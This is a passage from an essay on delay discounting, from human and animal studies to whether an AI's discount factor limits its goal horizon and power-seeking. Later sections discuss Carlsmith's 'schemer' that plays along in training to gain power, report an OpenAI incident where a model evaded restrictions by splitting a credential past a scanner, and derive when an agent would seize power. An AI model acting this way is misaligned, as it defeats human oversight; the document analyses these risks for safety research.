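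Steep discounting is also common in attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and in addiction to drugs, though *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* notes that studies of gambling and similar behavioural addictions don't all agree. All these comparisons are correlational. For drugs, Thorpe and colleagues cite evidence that causation runs in both directions, since steep discounting predicts later drug use and drug use makes discounting steeper.

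The genetic results are another reason for caution. People with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder discount more steeply than others, yet the genetic correlations between these disorders and k are slightly negative, at −0.16 and −0.10. The variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia tend, if anything, to go with patience. The steep discounting may therefore come from something else about having the illness, such as its symptoms, its treatment or the poverty that often follows. ADHD had a genetic correlation of 0.33 with k, but this was no longer significant after adjusting for education and cognitive ability.

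### Drugs that act on dopamine

Treatment for Parkinson's disease provides much better evidence of causation. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly. Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026) report in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* that up to 40% of patients develop problems such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, which are strongly associated with dopamine agonists. The problems usually stop when the patient lowers the dose or comes off the drug. Affected patients also tend to choose small immediate rewards over larger delayed ones.

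In *Aberrant striatal firing mediates impulsive decision-making in a mouse model*, Zhuang, Lemak and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in mice. They damaged some of the dopamine supply to the dorsal striatum and gave the mice a choice between a small immediate reward and a larger one after 0, 3, 6 or 9 seconds. Without the drug pramipexole, a common dopamine agonist, these mice discounted much as healthy mice did. With it, they chose the larger reward less often at every delay. The same dose didn't make healthy mice more impulsive, so the effect depended on the damage.

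At a delay of 0 seconds, even an extremely impatient animal should take the larger reward, but the treated mice did so less often. The researchers therefore fitted a curve with two parameters, one for sensitivity to the size of the reward and one, K, for sensitivity to delay. Pramipexole reduced sensitivity to size and increased K. Two days after the mice came off the drug, sensitivity to size had recovered but K was still raised. A second drug, which acts on a different type of dopamine receptor, increased K without clearly affecting sensitivity to size. If the researchers had only counted choices of the small reward, they would have attributed both of pramipexole's effects to impatience.

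The striatum has two main types of output neuron, which dopamine affects in opposite ways. In the damaged mice, pramipexole strongly changed the firing of both. Zhuang and colleagues then used engineered receptors to excite one type or inhibit the other, and either change made mice choose impulsively without any dopamine drug. This shows that striatal activity can cause impulsive choices, but not that ordinary differences between people have the same cause.

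Drugs that raise dopamine can make people either more or less patient. Harriet de Wit and colleagues found in 2002 that amphetamine made healthy volunteers more willing to wait, while Alex Pine and colleagues found in 2010 that L-DOPA made them less willing. In *Sense of agency and decision making*, Ashby (2026) proposes that extra dopamine reduces discounting unless levels are already unusually high, in which case it increases discounting. This theory could reconcile the two results, but because it allows either effect, it is hard to test without measuring each person's starting level. Ashby calls for more rigorous tests.

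### Trust, money and the marshmallow test

In the marshmallow test, which Walter Mischel developed in the 1960s, a young child can eat one treat now or get two by waiting for the experimenter to come back. Mischel and his colleagues later reported that children who had waited longer did better at school as teenagers, and many people took this as evidence that patience is a trait that forms early, lasts, and has large effects.

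*Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan, 2018) repeated the analysis with over 900 children, concentrating on 552 whose mothers hadn't finished college. Children who waited longer at four had higher achievement at 15, but the correlation was half as large as in the original work. It shrank by another two-thirds when the researchers accounted for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. Most of the difference was between children who couldn't wait 20 seconds and those who could. Some of these adjustments may remove part of a real effect, since self-control could itself help a child do well on early cognitive tests. Even so, waiting time by itself predicts much less than people used to think.

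To wait for a second treat, a child also has to believe it will come. In *Rational Snacking* (Celeste Kidd and colleagues, 2013), an experimenter promised 28 children better art supplies before the marshmallow test, then brought them to half the children and only apologized to the rest. The children who got the supplies waited 12 minutes on average for the second marshmallow, and the others waited three. A few minutes' experience of a broken promise had a large effect on a supposedly stable trait, although the sample was small and the children may have distrusted only this one adult.

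Adults respond to their finances in a similar way. Leandro Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, randomly assigned low-income Americans to be surveyed shortly before or shortly after payday. Those surveyed before payday were more drawn to immediate money but no more impatient about when to do a tedious task, which suggests that they needed the cash and hadn't become more short-sighted in general. Escobar and Vega Valero (2026), in *A systematic review of delay discounting among workers*, reviewed 16 studies and also found that available resources and a sudden loss of income affected discounting. Acute stress alone may not change how people discount money. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, found no effect in their meta-analysis. People do discount less, however, after vividly imagining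 their own future.

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues made the widest comparison in *The Globalizability of Temporal Discounting* (2022), testing 13,629 people in 61 countries with sums adjusted to local currencies and incomes. Departures from constant discounting, such as the magnitude effect, appeared consistently around the world. How much people discounted varied with their country's inequality and wider financial conditions, including inflation, but people on low incomes didn't differ significantly from others. This suggests that a country's economy can matter as much as a person's own income, though countries differ in so many ways that the correlations can't establish a cause.

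Inflation is likely to raise measured discount rates. If prices rise by 50% a year, $100 in a year buys what $67 buys today. Someone who takes $70 now instead of $100 in a year gets the better deal, but a researcher who fits k to the dollar amounts will record a high discount rate.

The kind of reward makes a difference too. People discount food faster than money, and they discount gains more steeply than losses, as Escobar and Vega Valero note. Whether the money is real seems to matter less, since *Reliability and validity of behavioral-economic measures*, a review of 34 studies, found similar responses to hypothetical and actual rewards. Amy Odum has shown that people who discount one good steeply tend to discount others steeply, which supports the trait view. But this pattern may not extend to every reward. In *Distinct delay discounting patterns in anorexia nervosa*, people's discounting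 of money was almost uncorrelated with their discounting of exercise, although a second measure in the same study suggested good agreement between the two.

### Which rate would a machine copy?

People probably have lasting differences in patience, and genes contribute to them. But the k that researchers measure also depends on the reward, the person's finances and how much they trust that the reward will arrive. A programmer who wanted to give a machine the human discount rate would have to decide which person to copy, at what age, for what kind of reward and under what conditions. Data from Kirby's comparison group would give a half-value delay of 77 days, but the same questionnaire can produce anything from four days to 17 years.

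The shape of the curve matters as much as the rate. With k = 0.013 per day, the hyperbola leaves a reward ten years away with about 2% of its value, so the machine would wait for it if it were more than about 50 times as large as an immediate reward. An exponential curve that reaches half value at the same delay would leave less than a trillionth of a per cent. Kirby's questions only cover delays of up to about six months, so neither figure is strong evidence of how people value the next decade.

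A programmer could instead copy whatever makes human discounting respond to circumstances, so that the machine's patience depends partly on its own situation. If people always kept their promises to it and it never ran short of resources, it might come to wait much longer for rewards than the people it was modelled on.

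## Whether the discount factor would set a brain-like AGI's horizon

Dopamine neurons in mice discount rewards over seconds, yet people save for decades. If the discount factor γ is 0.5 per second, the value of a reward a year away is multiplied by 0.5 to the power of 31.5 million, a decimal with about 9.5 million zeros after the point. Even at 0.9 per second, the highest estimate for mice, there are about 1.4 million zeros, so no pension would be large enough to make saving for it worthwhile.

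Neurons with much longer horizons could resolve the puzzle, but it is hard to see how a circuit could produce them. Leaving out the reward itself, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* writes the TD error in continuous time as

δ = dV/dt + (ln γ)V

Since ln γ is negative, the error is the rate at which value is rising minus a fraction of the value. That fraction is 69% per second when γ is 0.5. For a time constant of ten years, it is about three billionths per second, so the circuit's positive and negative responses would have to cancel almost perfectly. Ordinary noise in the neurons would probably be larger than the difference.

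Programmers who copied the brain's learning rule into a brain-like AGI might copy a γ of this size too. The AGI might then care only about the next few seconds, or it might still plan decades ahead, as people do.

### The case that γ sets the horizon

A learning rule with a discount factor pushes the agent towards the policy with the largest discounted sum of rewards. With γ at 0.5 per second, a reward a minute away adds less than a billionth of a billionth of its size to the value the agent is learning now. Suppose one policy leads to a fortune next year and another to ruin, and both give the same rewards for the first minute. Training won't push the agent towards either one. If the far-sighted policy gives even slightly less reward in that minute, training pushes the agent towards the other, so an agent that started out willing to make sacrifices for next year should gradually learn to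 stop making them.

This argument depends only on which behaviour gets reinforced, not on what the agent thinks about. It assumes that the agent gets enough practice to reach the optimum. People choose a career or a pension only a few times in their lives, so learning has little chance to eliminate a far-sighted choice. The argument also assumes that reward arrives only when the outcome does. In a brain, just thinking about an outcome can feel good or bad, and Steven Byrnes's account of motivation starts from this observation.

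### Choosing a plan because the thought of it appeals

In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Byrnes defines the valence of a thought as roughly how motivating or aversive it feels. On his account, the cortex generates a thought, such as going upstairs to fetch a sweater. What he calls thought assessors, circuits mostly in the striatum, use past experience to predict how good the thought is and which bodily reactions will follow. The innate steering subsystem combines these predictions with signals such as pain and hunger to set the thought's actual valence. A thought with positive valence persists and can control the muscles, while the cortex drops a thought with negative valence and tries another.

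A thought about an action can include the action's purpose. Someone who thinks of going to the gym to be fit by next summer is thinking about the exercise and the fitness together. If the appeal of fitness outweighs the dislike of exercise, the whole thought has positive valence now, and the person goes. The person needs only a concept of the outcome that already seems good and a belief that the plan leads there, so the value of being fit doesn't have to pass back through millions of seconds. Such a goal can be for any date the person can think about.

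Byrnes also doubts that the brain computes the discounted sum in RL textbooks. In ordinary TD learning, the agent corrects V(s) towards r + γV(s′). He suggests that brains use something closer to a switch:

- When the steering subsystem has good evidence of its own, such as the warmth of the sweater, its judgement becomes the target for V(s).
- The rest of the time, the target is simply V(s′), the next prediction, with no discount.

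Value then predicts the next such judgement, however long it takes to arrive. The person on the stairs keeps climbing because nothing has contradicted the prediction that the plan is good, even though nothing has confirmed it yet. Byrnes supports this by pointing out that if value added up all future reward, a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds should seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20, but it doesn't.

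Dopamine recordings are evidence against a switch with no discounting. In Masset and colleagues' cued-delay task, water was the next reward after every odour, so such a switch would produce equal responses. The neurons instead responded less when the wait was longer. Byrnes allows that the real rule may lie somewhere between a switch and a sum, and that the brain probably has some adjustable parameter for discounting, which his simplified model leaves out. His argument is therefore compatible with the brain having a γ, provided that γ doesn't shrink a plan's appeal in proportion to the number of seconds until its reward arrives.

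### How short-range learning could support long plans

Passing value back to earlier cues can't explain saving for retirement, because each step back multiplies the value by the discount factor γ again. Byrnes adds that if value moved back by a third of a second with each attempt, a person would need about ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead.

He answers that some thoughts last. The idea of going out for lunch is active on the bus and still active at the first bite, so the brain can connect it with the food after a single meal. This avoids the slow learning, but it avoids the discounting only if γ applies when the mental state changes rather than at fixed time intervals. Mohebi and colleagues suggested something similar for regions of the striatum, though the differences they were explaining involved delays of seconds.

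The brain also has at least one learning rule that spans hours. Someone who feels sick may come to dislike a food they ate a few hours earlier, even if a winding road caused the nausea. They don't come to dislike whatever they tasted a few seconds earlier. Evolution seems to have matched this rule to the time bad food takes to cause nausea, but the rule applies only to food.

Secondary rewards, such as money, do more to extend the horizon. A textbook agent values money at the discounted value of what it will buy, so money adds nothing to its horizon. But people can enjoy watching a balance grow even if they won't spend it for thirty years. If money has become rewarding in itself, a saver is rewarded every month as the balance grows.

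Approval works in a similar way, although Byrnes thinks it is an innate reward rather than a learned one. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes how a person who feels good when a friend thinks well of them comes to feel good when imagining the friend's opinion. They can then take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching. Someone raised among careful savers can feel proud within seconds of saving, so the long horizon comes from the community's norms rather than from the timing of the person's own reward. In a community that admires expensive cars, the same reward would work against saving.

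A person with a good model of the world can also imagine an outcome and judge it as if it were happening now. Byrnes's example is a Swedish cake, prinsesstårta, that he ate once and wanted again two years later. A daydream about the cake has positive valence, a workable plan to get one has higher valence, and a decision to order it has higher valence still, so thoughts tend to progress from the daydream to a call to the bakery.

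A reader objected that a vivid daydream about cake should bring the cake to mind more strongly than a dull trip to a cash machine, although the trip is more likely to end in cake. Byrnes replied that people can tell plans from fantasies, so the cortex must carry some signal that distinguishes them, and the thought assessors could learn to use it. This step matters because it turns a distant goal into action. Byrnes's account of it is plausible, but he says he has no rigorous model of it.

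A conventional planning program multiplies each imagined reward by the discount factor, γ, for every simulated step. With γ at 0.5, an outcome a year away keeps almost none of its value if each step is a second, 0.02% if each step is a month, and 6% if the plan reaches it in four steps. If a brain-like AGI planned this way, γ and the size of its steps would together set its horizon. If it instead judged each imagined outcome as a whole, without discounting at every step, the main limit might be how well it could predict outcomes, as it is for Gabaix and Laibson's agents.

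Commitments let people act on a distant goal without valuing it highly all the time. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a savings plan in which workers agreed to put part of each future pay rise into their pensions. Signing up cost them nothing that day, so a few minutes of mild concern about retirement could change how much they saved for years. Thaler and Benartzi reported in 2004 that 78% of the workers offered the plan joined, and that those who joined raised their saving from 3.5% to 13.6% of their pay over 40 months.

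Byrnes argues that commitments usually favour long-term goals over immediate urges because making a commitment requires people to think about themselves, which reminds them of how they look to others and brings in pride. A person on hunger strike wants both food and freedom, and Byrnes traces both desires to innate drives, but pride supports only the strike. Pride can also lead someone who feels sick to order a cake for next week. The thought of eating is unpleasant, but they may like to see themselves as a person who plans ahead.

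### What shaping shows formally

Engineers often give an agent extra rewards for making progress, a practice called reward shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out a form of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this reward to each move from s to s′:

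F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does next. Every plan loses the same amount, so the ranking of plans doesn't change.

That result holds when the extra reward uses the agent's own γ. If it uses a higher γ, the agent can behave as if it had a longer horizon. In the corridor example, an agent with a γ of 0.5 takes the exit beside A instead of walking on to the goal. Suppose the potentials of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the values that an agent with a γ of 0.9 learns. The table shows what each option at A is then worth to the agent with a γ of 0.5.

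| Extra reward | Walking to the goal | Taking the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | −0.56 | −0.31 |
| 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | −0.31 |

When the extra reward uses the agent's own γ of 0.5, the value of both options falls by 0.81, so the agent still takes the exit. When it uses 0.9 instead, every step towards the goal gives a reward of zero and the exit gives −0.31, so the agent continues towards the goal. It would do so even if its own γ were 0, because the immediate reward contains all the information about the distant goal and already makes the first step better than the exit.

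The potentials still need a source, which in the example was an agent that looked further ahead. In people, they could come from evolution (through innate rewards such as approval), from the advice and customs of others, or from a person's own world model, as with the cake. A low γ in the learning rule therefore does not limit an agent's goal horizon, but knowledge about the distant future has to reach the agent by some other route.

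### Imagining the future

If people judge distant rewards by imagining them, helping them imagine the future should make them more patient. Jan Peters and Christian Büchel tested this in 2010 by asking people about events they had planned for the coming months, such as a holiday, and then having them choose between €20 now and a larger sum later. On some trials, the screen also showed a few words about an event planned for around the date of the later payment. People chose to wait more often on those trials. The money and the delay were the same on both kinds of trial, so a fixed discount for delay can't explain the difference.

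Later studies of this episodic future thinking, or imagining specific events in one's own future, support the result. Sarah Rösch and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes from 48 articles and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. The effect was stronger when the imagined events were positive, vivid and related to the choice, and it remained after correction for publication bias. These experiments suggest that delayed rewards lose part of their value because people imagine them only vaguely.

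Some of the effect could come from participants guessing what the researchers hope to find. A reminder of a holiday also gives people a use for the money, which may raise the value of the payment without changing how much they discount it for delay. The studies mostly cover sums of money over weeks or months, so they provide little evidence about a thirty-year plan.

Brain damage left a patient known as K.C. unable to recall events from his past or imagine events in his future. When Donna Kwan and colleagues (2012) gave him choices about money, he still discounted at a rate within the normal range, although he couldn't explain why he preferred a larger, later sum or say what he might do with it. This counts against the idea that people must picture a future scene to value it. It fits better with Byrnes's account, which requires only that some thought about the money has positive valence,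 and with the idea that money is rewarding in itself.

### Food for tomorrow's breakfast

Some animals prepare for needs many hours away. In an experiment by Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007), western scrub-jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments, one that always contained breakfast and one that never did. After three mornings in each, the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds nuts in the evening that they could store. The birds stored more in the compartment without breakfast, although nobody had rewarded them for storing food there and they would not benefit until the next morning.

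Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis argued that the jays needn't have imagined the next morning. They might have an innate tendency to spread their food around, or to store it where they remember being hungry. This objection matters more for whether birds think about the future than it does for γ. If it is right, evolution has made storing food in certain places immediately rewarding, as an engineer does with shaping. Either way, a bird whose neurons discount over seconds can act in a way that benefits it the next day.

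Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get grapes from a device. They then blocked access to the device, let the apes pick from several suitable and unsuitable objects, and sent them to another room for an hour. The apes often took a suitable tool with them and brought it back when they could use it. Two of them also did this when the gap was 14 hours. In a later study, Mathias and Helena Osvath found that two chimpanzees and an orangutan would often take a tool they could use about an hour later instead of a piece of fruit they could eat immediately.

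The apes may have chosen the tool because they had learned to value it, as people learn to value money, so their choices don't necessarily contradict steep discounting. During training, they got food within seconds of using the tool. Johan Lind (2018) simulated animals that learned only by association and reproduced the main results of several planning experiments with apes and ravens. A preference for a tool over fruit therefore isn't enough to tell a planner from an animal that has learned to like tools, though apes could have both foresight and associative learning.

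### An experiment that could separate the two views

Recordings from mice waiting for water can't show whether the discount factor would set a brain-like AGI's horizon, because the mice had nothing to plan. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) argues more generally that experimenters usually try to replace a subject's own goals with theirs, and then underestimate how much goals drive behaviour outside the laboratory.

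Artificial agents would make a cleaner test. Suppose engineers built one with a detailed world model, an innate reward for approval and a γ of 0.5 per second in its value learning. Both sides would expect it to work on a year-long project if people praised its progress every day, but they disagree about what it would do without the praise.

| Change to the agent or its task | If γ sets the horizon | If the appeal of the whole plan sets it |
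|---|---|---|
| Engineers move the outcome from a second away to a year away | The agent stops giving anything up for it | Little changes, provided the agent can still predict the outcome |
| Engineers raise γ from 0.5 to 0.9 per second | The time constant of its choices rises from 1.4 to 9.5 seconds | Choices over seconds change, but long plans hardly do |
| The agent's world model improves | Its choices still ignore anything beyond the first minute or so | It takes account of more distant outcomes |
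| The agent repeatedly pays a small immediate cost for a distant outcome | Training removes the habit | The habit lasts while the thought of the outcome still appeals |

To measure the goal horizon, the engineers would offer the agent two actions that are the same except that one leads to a better outcome after a chosen delay and carries a small immediate penalty. Without the penalty, an exact exponential discounter would choose the better outcome however far away it was, because discounting never shrinks its advantage to zero. The outcome should also be new to the agent, so that no cue or tool connected with it has already acquired value. People must approve of both actions equally, or the agent might just be choosing the one they praise.

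The engineers would then vary the distance and γ separately, and keep training the agent after its first choice, because its later choices are as informative as the first. An agent might begin a long-range plan because its world model makes the plan appealing, then lose interest as hundreds of small penalties train its thought assessors to rate such plans as bad. In that case Byrnes would be right about how the agent chooses, but γ would still limit how long its distant goals lasted.

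Researchers could make the same comparison in mice if they learned to adjust the balance of the accumbens circuit that seems to set γ. They could then test whether the adjustment changes how the mice choose between rewards a few seconds apart and how much food they hoard for the next day. If the choices changed but the hoarding didn't, that would suggest that the γ of these neurons governs only short-range behaviour.

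## Whether conventionally trained agents care past the end of an episode

The end of an episode limits which results can earn an agent reward, but it doesn't directly limit what the trained agent wants. Suppose engineers reward an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The agent might learn to want coins only within those ten minutes, or to want coins after that too. If it never has to choose between coins now and coins later, both goals produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward. The example comes from *Scheming AIs* (2023), in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether an AI might behave well in training to gain power afterwards.

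Carlsmith notes that something similar has happened in people. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected anyone for caring about what happens in a trillion years, yet some people do care.

### Where an episode really ends

Carlsmith uses "intuitive episode" for the unit that engineers choose to treat as an episode, such as a game of chess. He defines the "incentivised episode" as the period after an action in which its consequences can affect how training changes the agent. If training runs from January to July, the incentivised episode can't last more than six months. It may be much shorter, but its length depends on the training algorithm, and engineers can easily misjudge it. For instance, someone who treats each word that a language model predicts as a separate episode would underestimate the length, because the network's calculations for one word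 also feed into its predictions of later words. Training therefore also favours calculations that improve those later predictions.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a simple test for this kind of mistake. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
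|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately and loses a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set γ to 0, so the agent was supposed to care only about the present reward and defect.

A plain policy-gradient learner, which makes an action more likely when a good reward follows it, passed the test by defecting. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's γ was still 0. The algorithm tended to keep agents that had been cooperating because they had higher scores when it compared them.

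Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated value for each action, sometimes failed without any such selection. The agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, and in two of another five that Carlsmith reprints. If both previous choices were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent tends to repeat its previous choice, so it mostly gets 0 for cooperating during a streak of cooperation and −0.5 for defecting during a streak of defection. It can therefore estimate that cooperating is just as good as defecting.

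Krueger and colleagues largely prevented the problem by moving each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefited from its cooperation. This worked much less well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made the system better at predicting what users would click, but also changed the users' interests faster and further.

The agents in the cooperation test were too simple to have goals in any useful sense, since a single adjustable number determined the policy-gradient learner's behaviour. The test shows that training can reinforce later effects even when γ is 0, but not that a more capable agent would come to want those effects.

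### Would training produce longer goals?

Carlsmith's main argument that a model's goals may reach beyond the episode is that goals don't normally have time limits. If a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem, it may learn to want the problem solved, and it needn't stop wanting that when the time is up. Making it indifferent to everything afterwards could take extra training. The model may also measure time in steps or words rather than hours, and a limit of 100 keystrokes wouldn't teach it to stop caring at any particular date.

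However, training doesn't directly reward goals that extend past the episode, and it penalises them whenever they reduce reward within it. Suppose the model spends its five minutes writing an appeal for someone to solve the problem this century, because it calculates that this gives the best chance of an eventual solution. It gets no reward, and training makes it less likely to do this again. Engineers can also test for long-term goals. For example, they can offer the coin collector a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, then train it to take the coins now.

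This remedy is most reliable before the agent understands that it is in training. After that, an agent that wants coins forever may take the coins now because it expects the engineers to change its goal if it waits. It then behaves like an agent that wants coins only within the episode, so training has nothing to correct. Carlsmith calls an agent a schemer if it plays along in this way to get power later.

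Training might extend an agent's goal past the end of the episode. Suppose an agent is curious only about things within the episode, and its curiosity sometimes lowers its reward. If it cared about satisfying its curiosity over all time, it might behave perfectly for now to protect its chance of exploring later, and so earn more reward. But training changes a network in small steps, and each step has to improve the reward. Slightly longer-lasting curiosity probably wouldn't give the agent a reason to behave this way. Carlsmith compares extending the goal through small steps to turning a man who wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by making tiny changes to his synapses. He doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what small changes can achieve in large networks are unreliable.

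Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that companies might run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most". He expects an agent trained this way to learn to seek reward within that time. Taking over the world would make sense only for an agent with a much longer-term goal, which he thinks is possible but not the default.

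A goal can be about the episode and still require a model to look past the episode's end. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants no one to ever edit the record of its reward. Such a model would have a reason to guard the database indefinitely, so he advises caution about changing rewards after an episode ends.

The argument from training pressure is strong only for goals that regularly reduce the agent's reward, so we can't use it to determine how far ahead a particular model's goals extend.

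### What language models choose

Researchers have tested language models much as they test people, by offering them hypothetical sums of money. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 in 1 to 60 months. They estimated each model's indifference point at every delay and used these to draw a discount curve. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted a hyperbola closely and an exponential poorly. The hyperbola fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

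Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But this can't be inferred from the shape of a discount curve without knowing how steep it is. A hyperbola with k = 1 per month leaves a reward 60 months away with 1.6% of its value, whereas an exponential that loses 1% a month leaves 55%. The main analysis also excluded models whose choices didn't produce a consistent curve.

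Studies disagree about how patient the models are. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), all the models discounted more steeply than people over delays of one month to 50 years. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models towards the patient end, though four had a δ above 1, as if money gained value with delay. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't respond to the delay and the extra payment in the orderly way that discounting implies. The studies used different models and questions, so they don't establish a trend.

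The models may partly be repeating what they have read about people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) quotes a model that preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four, but chose to wait when the earlier sum fell to 16 cents. When asked to explain the switch, it referred to how humans value rewards and mentioned hyperbolic discounting, an answer a model can give without having any use for the money.

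*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) defends the use of simple choices between two options because they separate preference from effort, attention and planning. This makes the answers easier to compare but less informative about how an agent acts during a task, because an agent's goal horizon depends partly on whether it notices a distant opportunity and plans how to reach it.

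Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' preferences predict their answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest just over 60% of the time. That is far better than guessing among many paintings, but the test only compares written answers with other written answers.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the principles a model states in general terms from the preferences it reveals when choosing in detailed scenarios. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that earlier research found substantial differences between the two. A discount curve from a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would give up anything during a task to get a result after the task ends. Researchers could check this by applying the test proposed for brain-like agents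 to outcomes after the episode ends.

### Why METR's time horizon is something else

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models. This measure is easy to confuse with a goal horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

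METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

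Time horizons partly reflect foresight within a task. METR uses tasks that can't easily be divided into independent pieces, so an agent often has to take early steps that are useful only later. But time horizons don't measure what a model wants to happen after the task is over, since a model could write a complicated program without caring whether it still works tomorrow.

OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes in the 2025 paper. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks, but the best models soon reached the limits of those tasks. The newest entry on METR's chart, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview added in May 2026, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

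### Longer episodes, memory and continual experience

Companies want AI systems to do longer jobs, which gives them a reason to train on longer episodes. Carlsmith points out that his argument against goals beyond the episode is just as strong for a month-long episode as for a five-minute one. He still thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because they give a model practice in thinking about distant consequences.

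Engineers can also use short episodes to train an AI for distant results. If a company wants an AI to maximise its profit over a year, it can't practically wait a year to score every attempt, but it could reward actions that a good judge expects to increase the year's profit. The AI might learn to pursue profit, or it might learn to impress the judge. Because judges score actions before the long-term results are known, they may also encourage a different long-term goal without noticing. Some concern for the distant future is intentional, though, since a company wants its chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years.

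Persistent memory gives agents another way to affect later episodes. Suppose an agent spends part of today's episode writing notes that help it tomorrow. If training scores each day separately, the time spent on notes only reduces today's reward, as cooperating does in Krueger and colleagues' test. But if engineers keep the agents that do best over a month, they will favour those that write useful notes.

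In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn mostly from their own experience. TechTalks' article on the proposal, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), explains that today's language models have short conversations and carry little or nothing over from one to the next. Silver and Sutton want each agent to have a single, long stream of experience, as a person does, so that it could adapt to changes and work towards long-term goals. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* describes systems with memory and the ability to take in very long texts as early signs of this.

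An agent learning from a continuous stream would have no end of an episode to limit which results could earn reward. The limit would come from the discount factor, if there was one, and from how long the agent had been learning. This would weaken Shah's argument for expecting short-term goals, since the argument relies on training over a week or a month.

Longer tasks are already changing how companies deploy models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company tested internally. When security restrictions blocked earlier models, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often looked for a way around the restrictions. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses.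 The task came from a public benchmark, whose instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restrictions, then posted its results on GitHub.

On another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable alone, so OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better. When it replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It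 then restored limited internal access to the model.

In both incidents the model was pursuing its current task, so they are evidence of persistence but not of a goal that extends beyond the episode. The effects still outlasted the episode. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

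## The case that steep discounting would curb power-seeking

An agent that seeks more money, computing power or protection from shutdown usually has to spend time getting it, which leaves less time for whatever earns reward now. If the agent barely values later rewards, it has little reason to make that trade, even if it could succeed and knows how large the later reward would be.

### How large the prize would have to be

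Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step. It could instead spend d steps gaining control of more resources, earning nothing in the meantime, and then earn G units per step for good. The two options are worth

Carrying on: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Seizing power: γ^d × G/(1 − γ)

The agent seizes power only if γ^d × G is more than 1. Since γ = e^(−1/τ), where τ is the time constant, this is the same as

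τ > d/ln G

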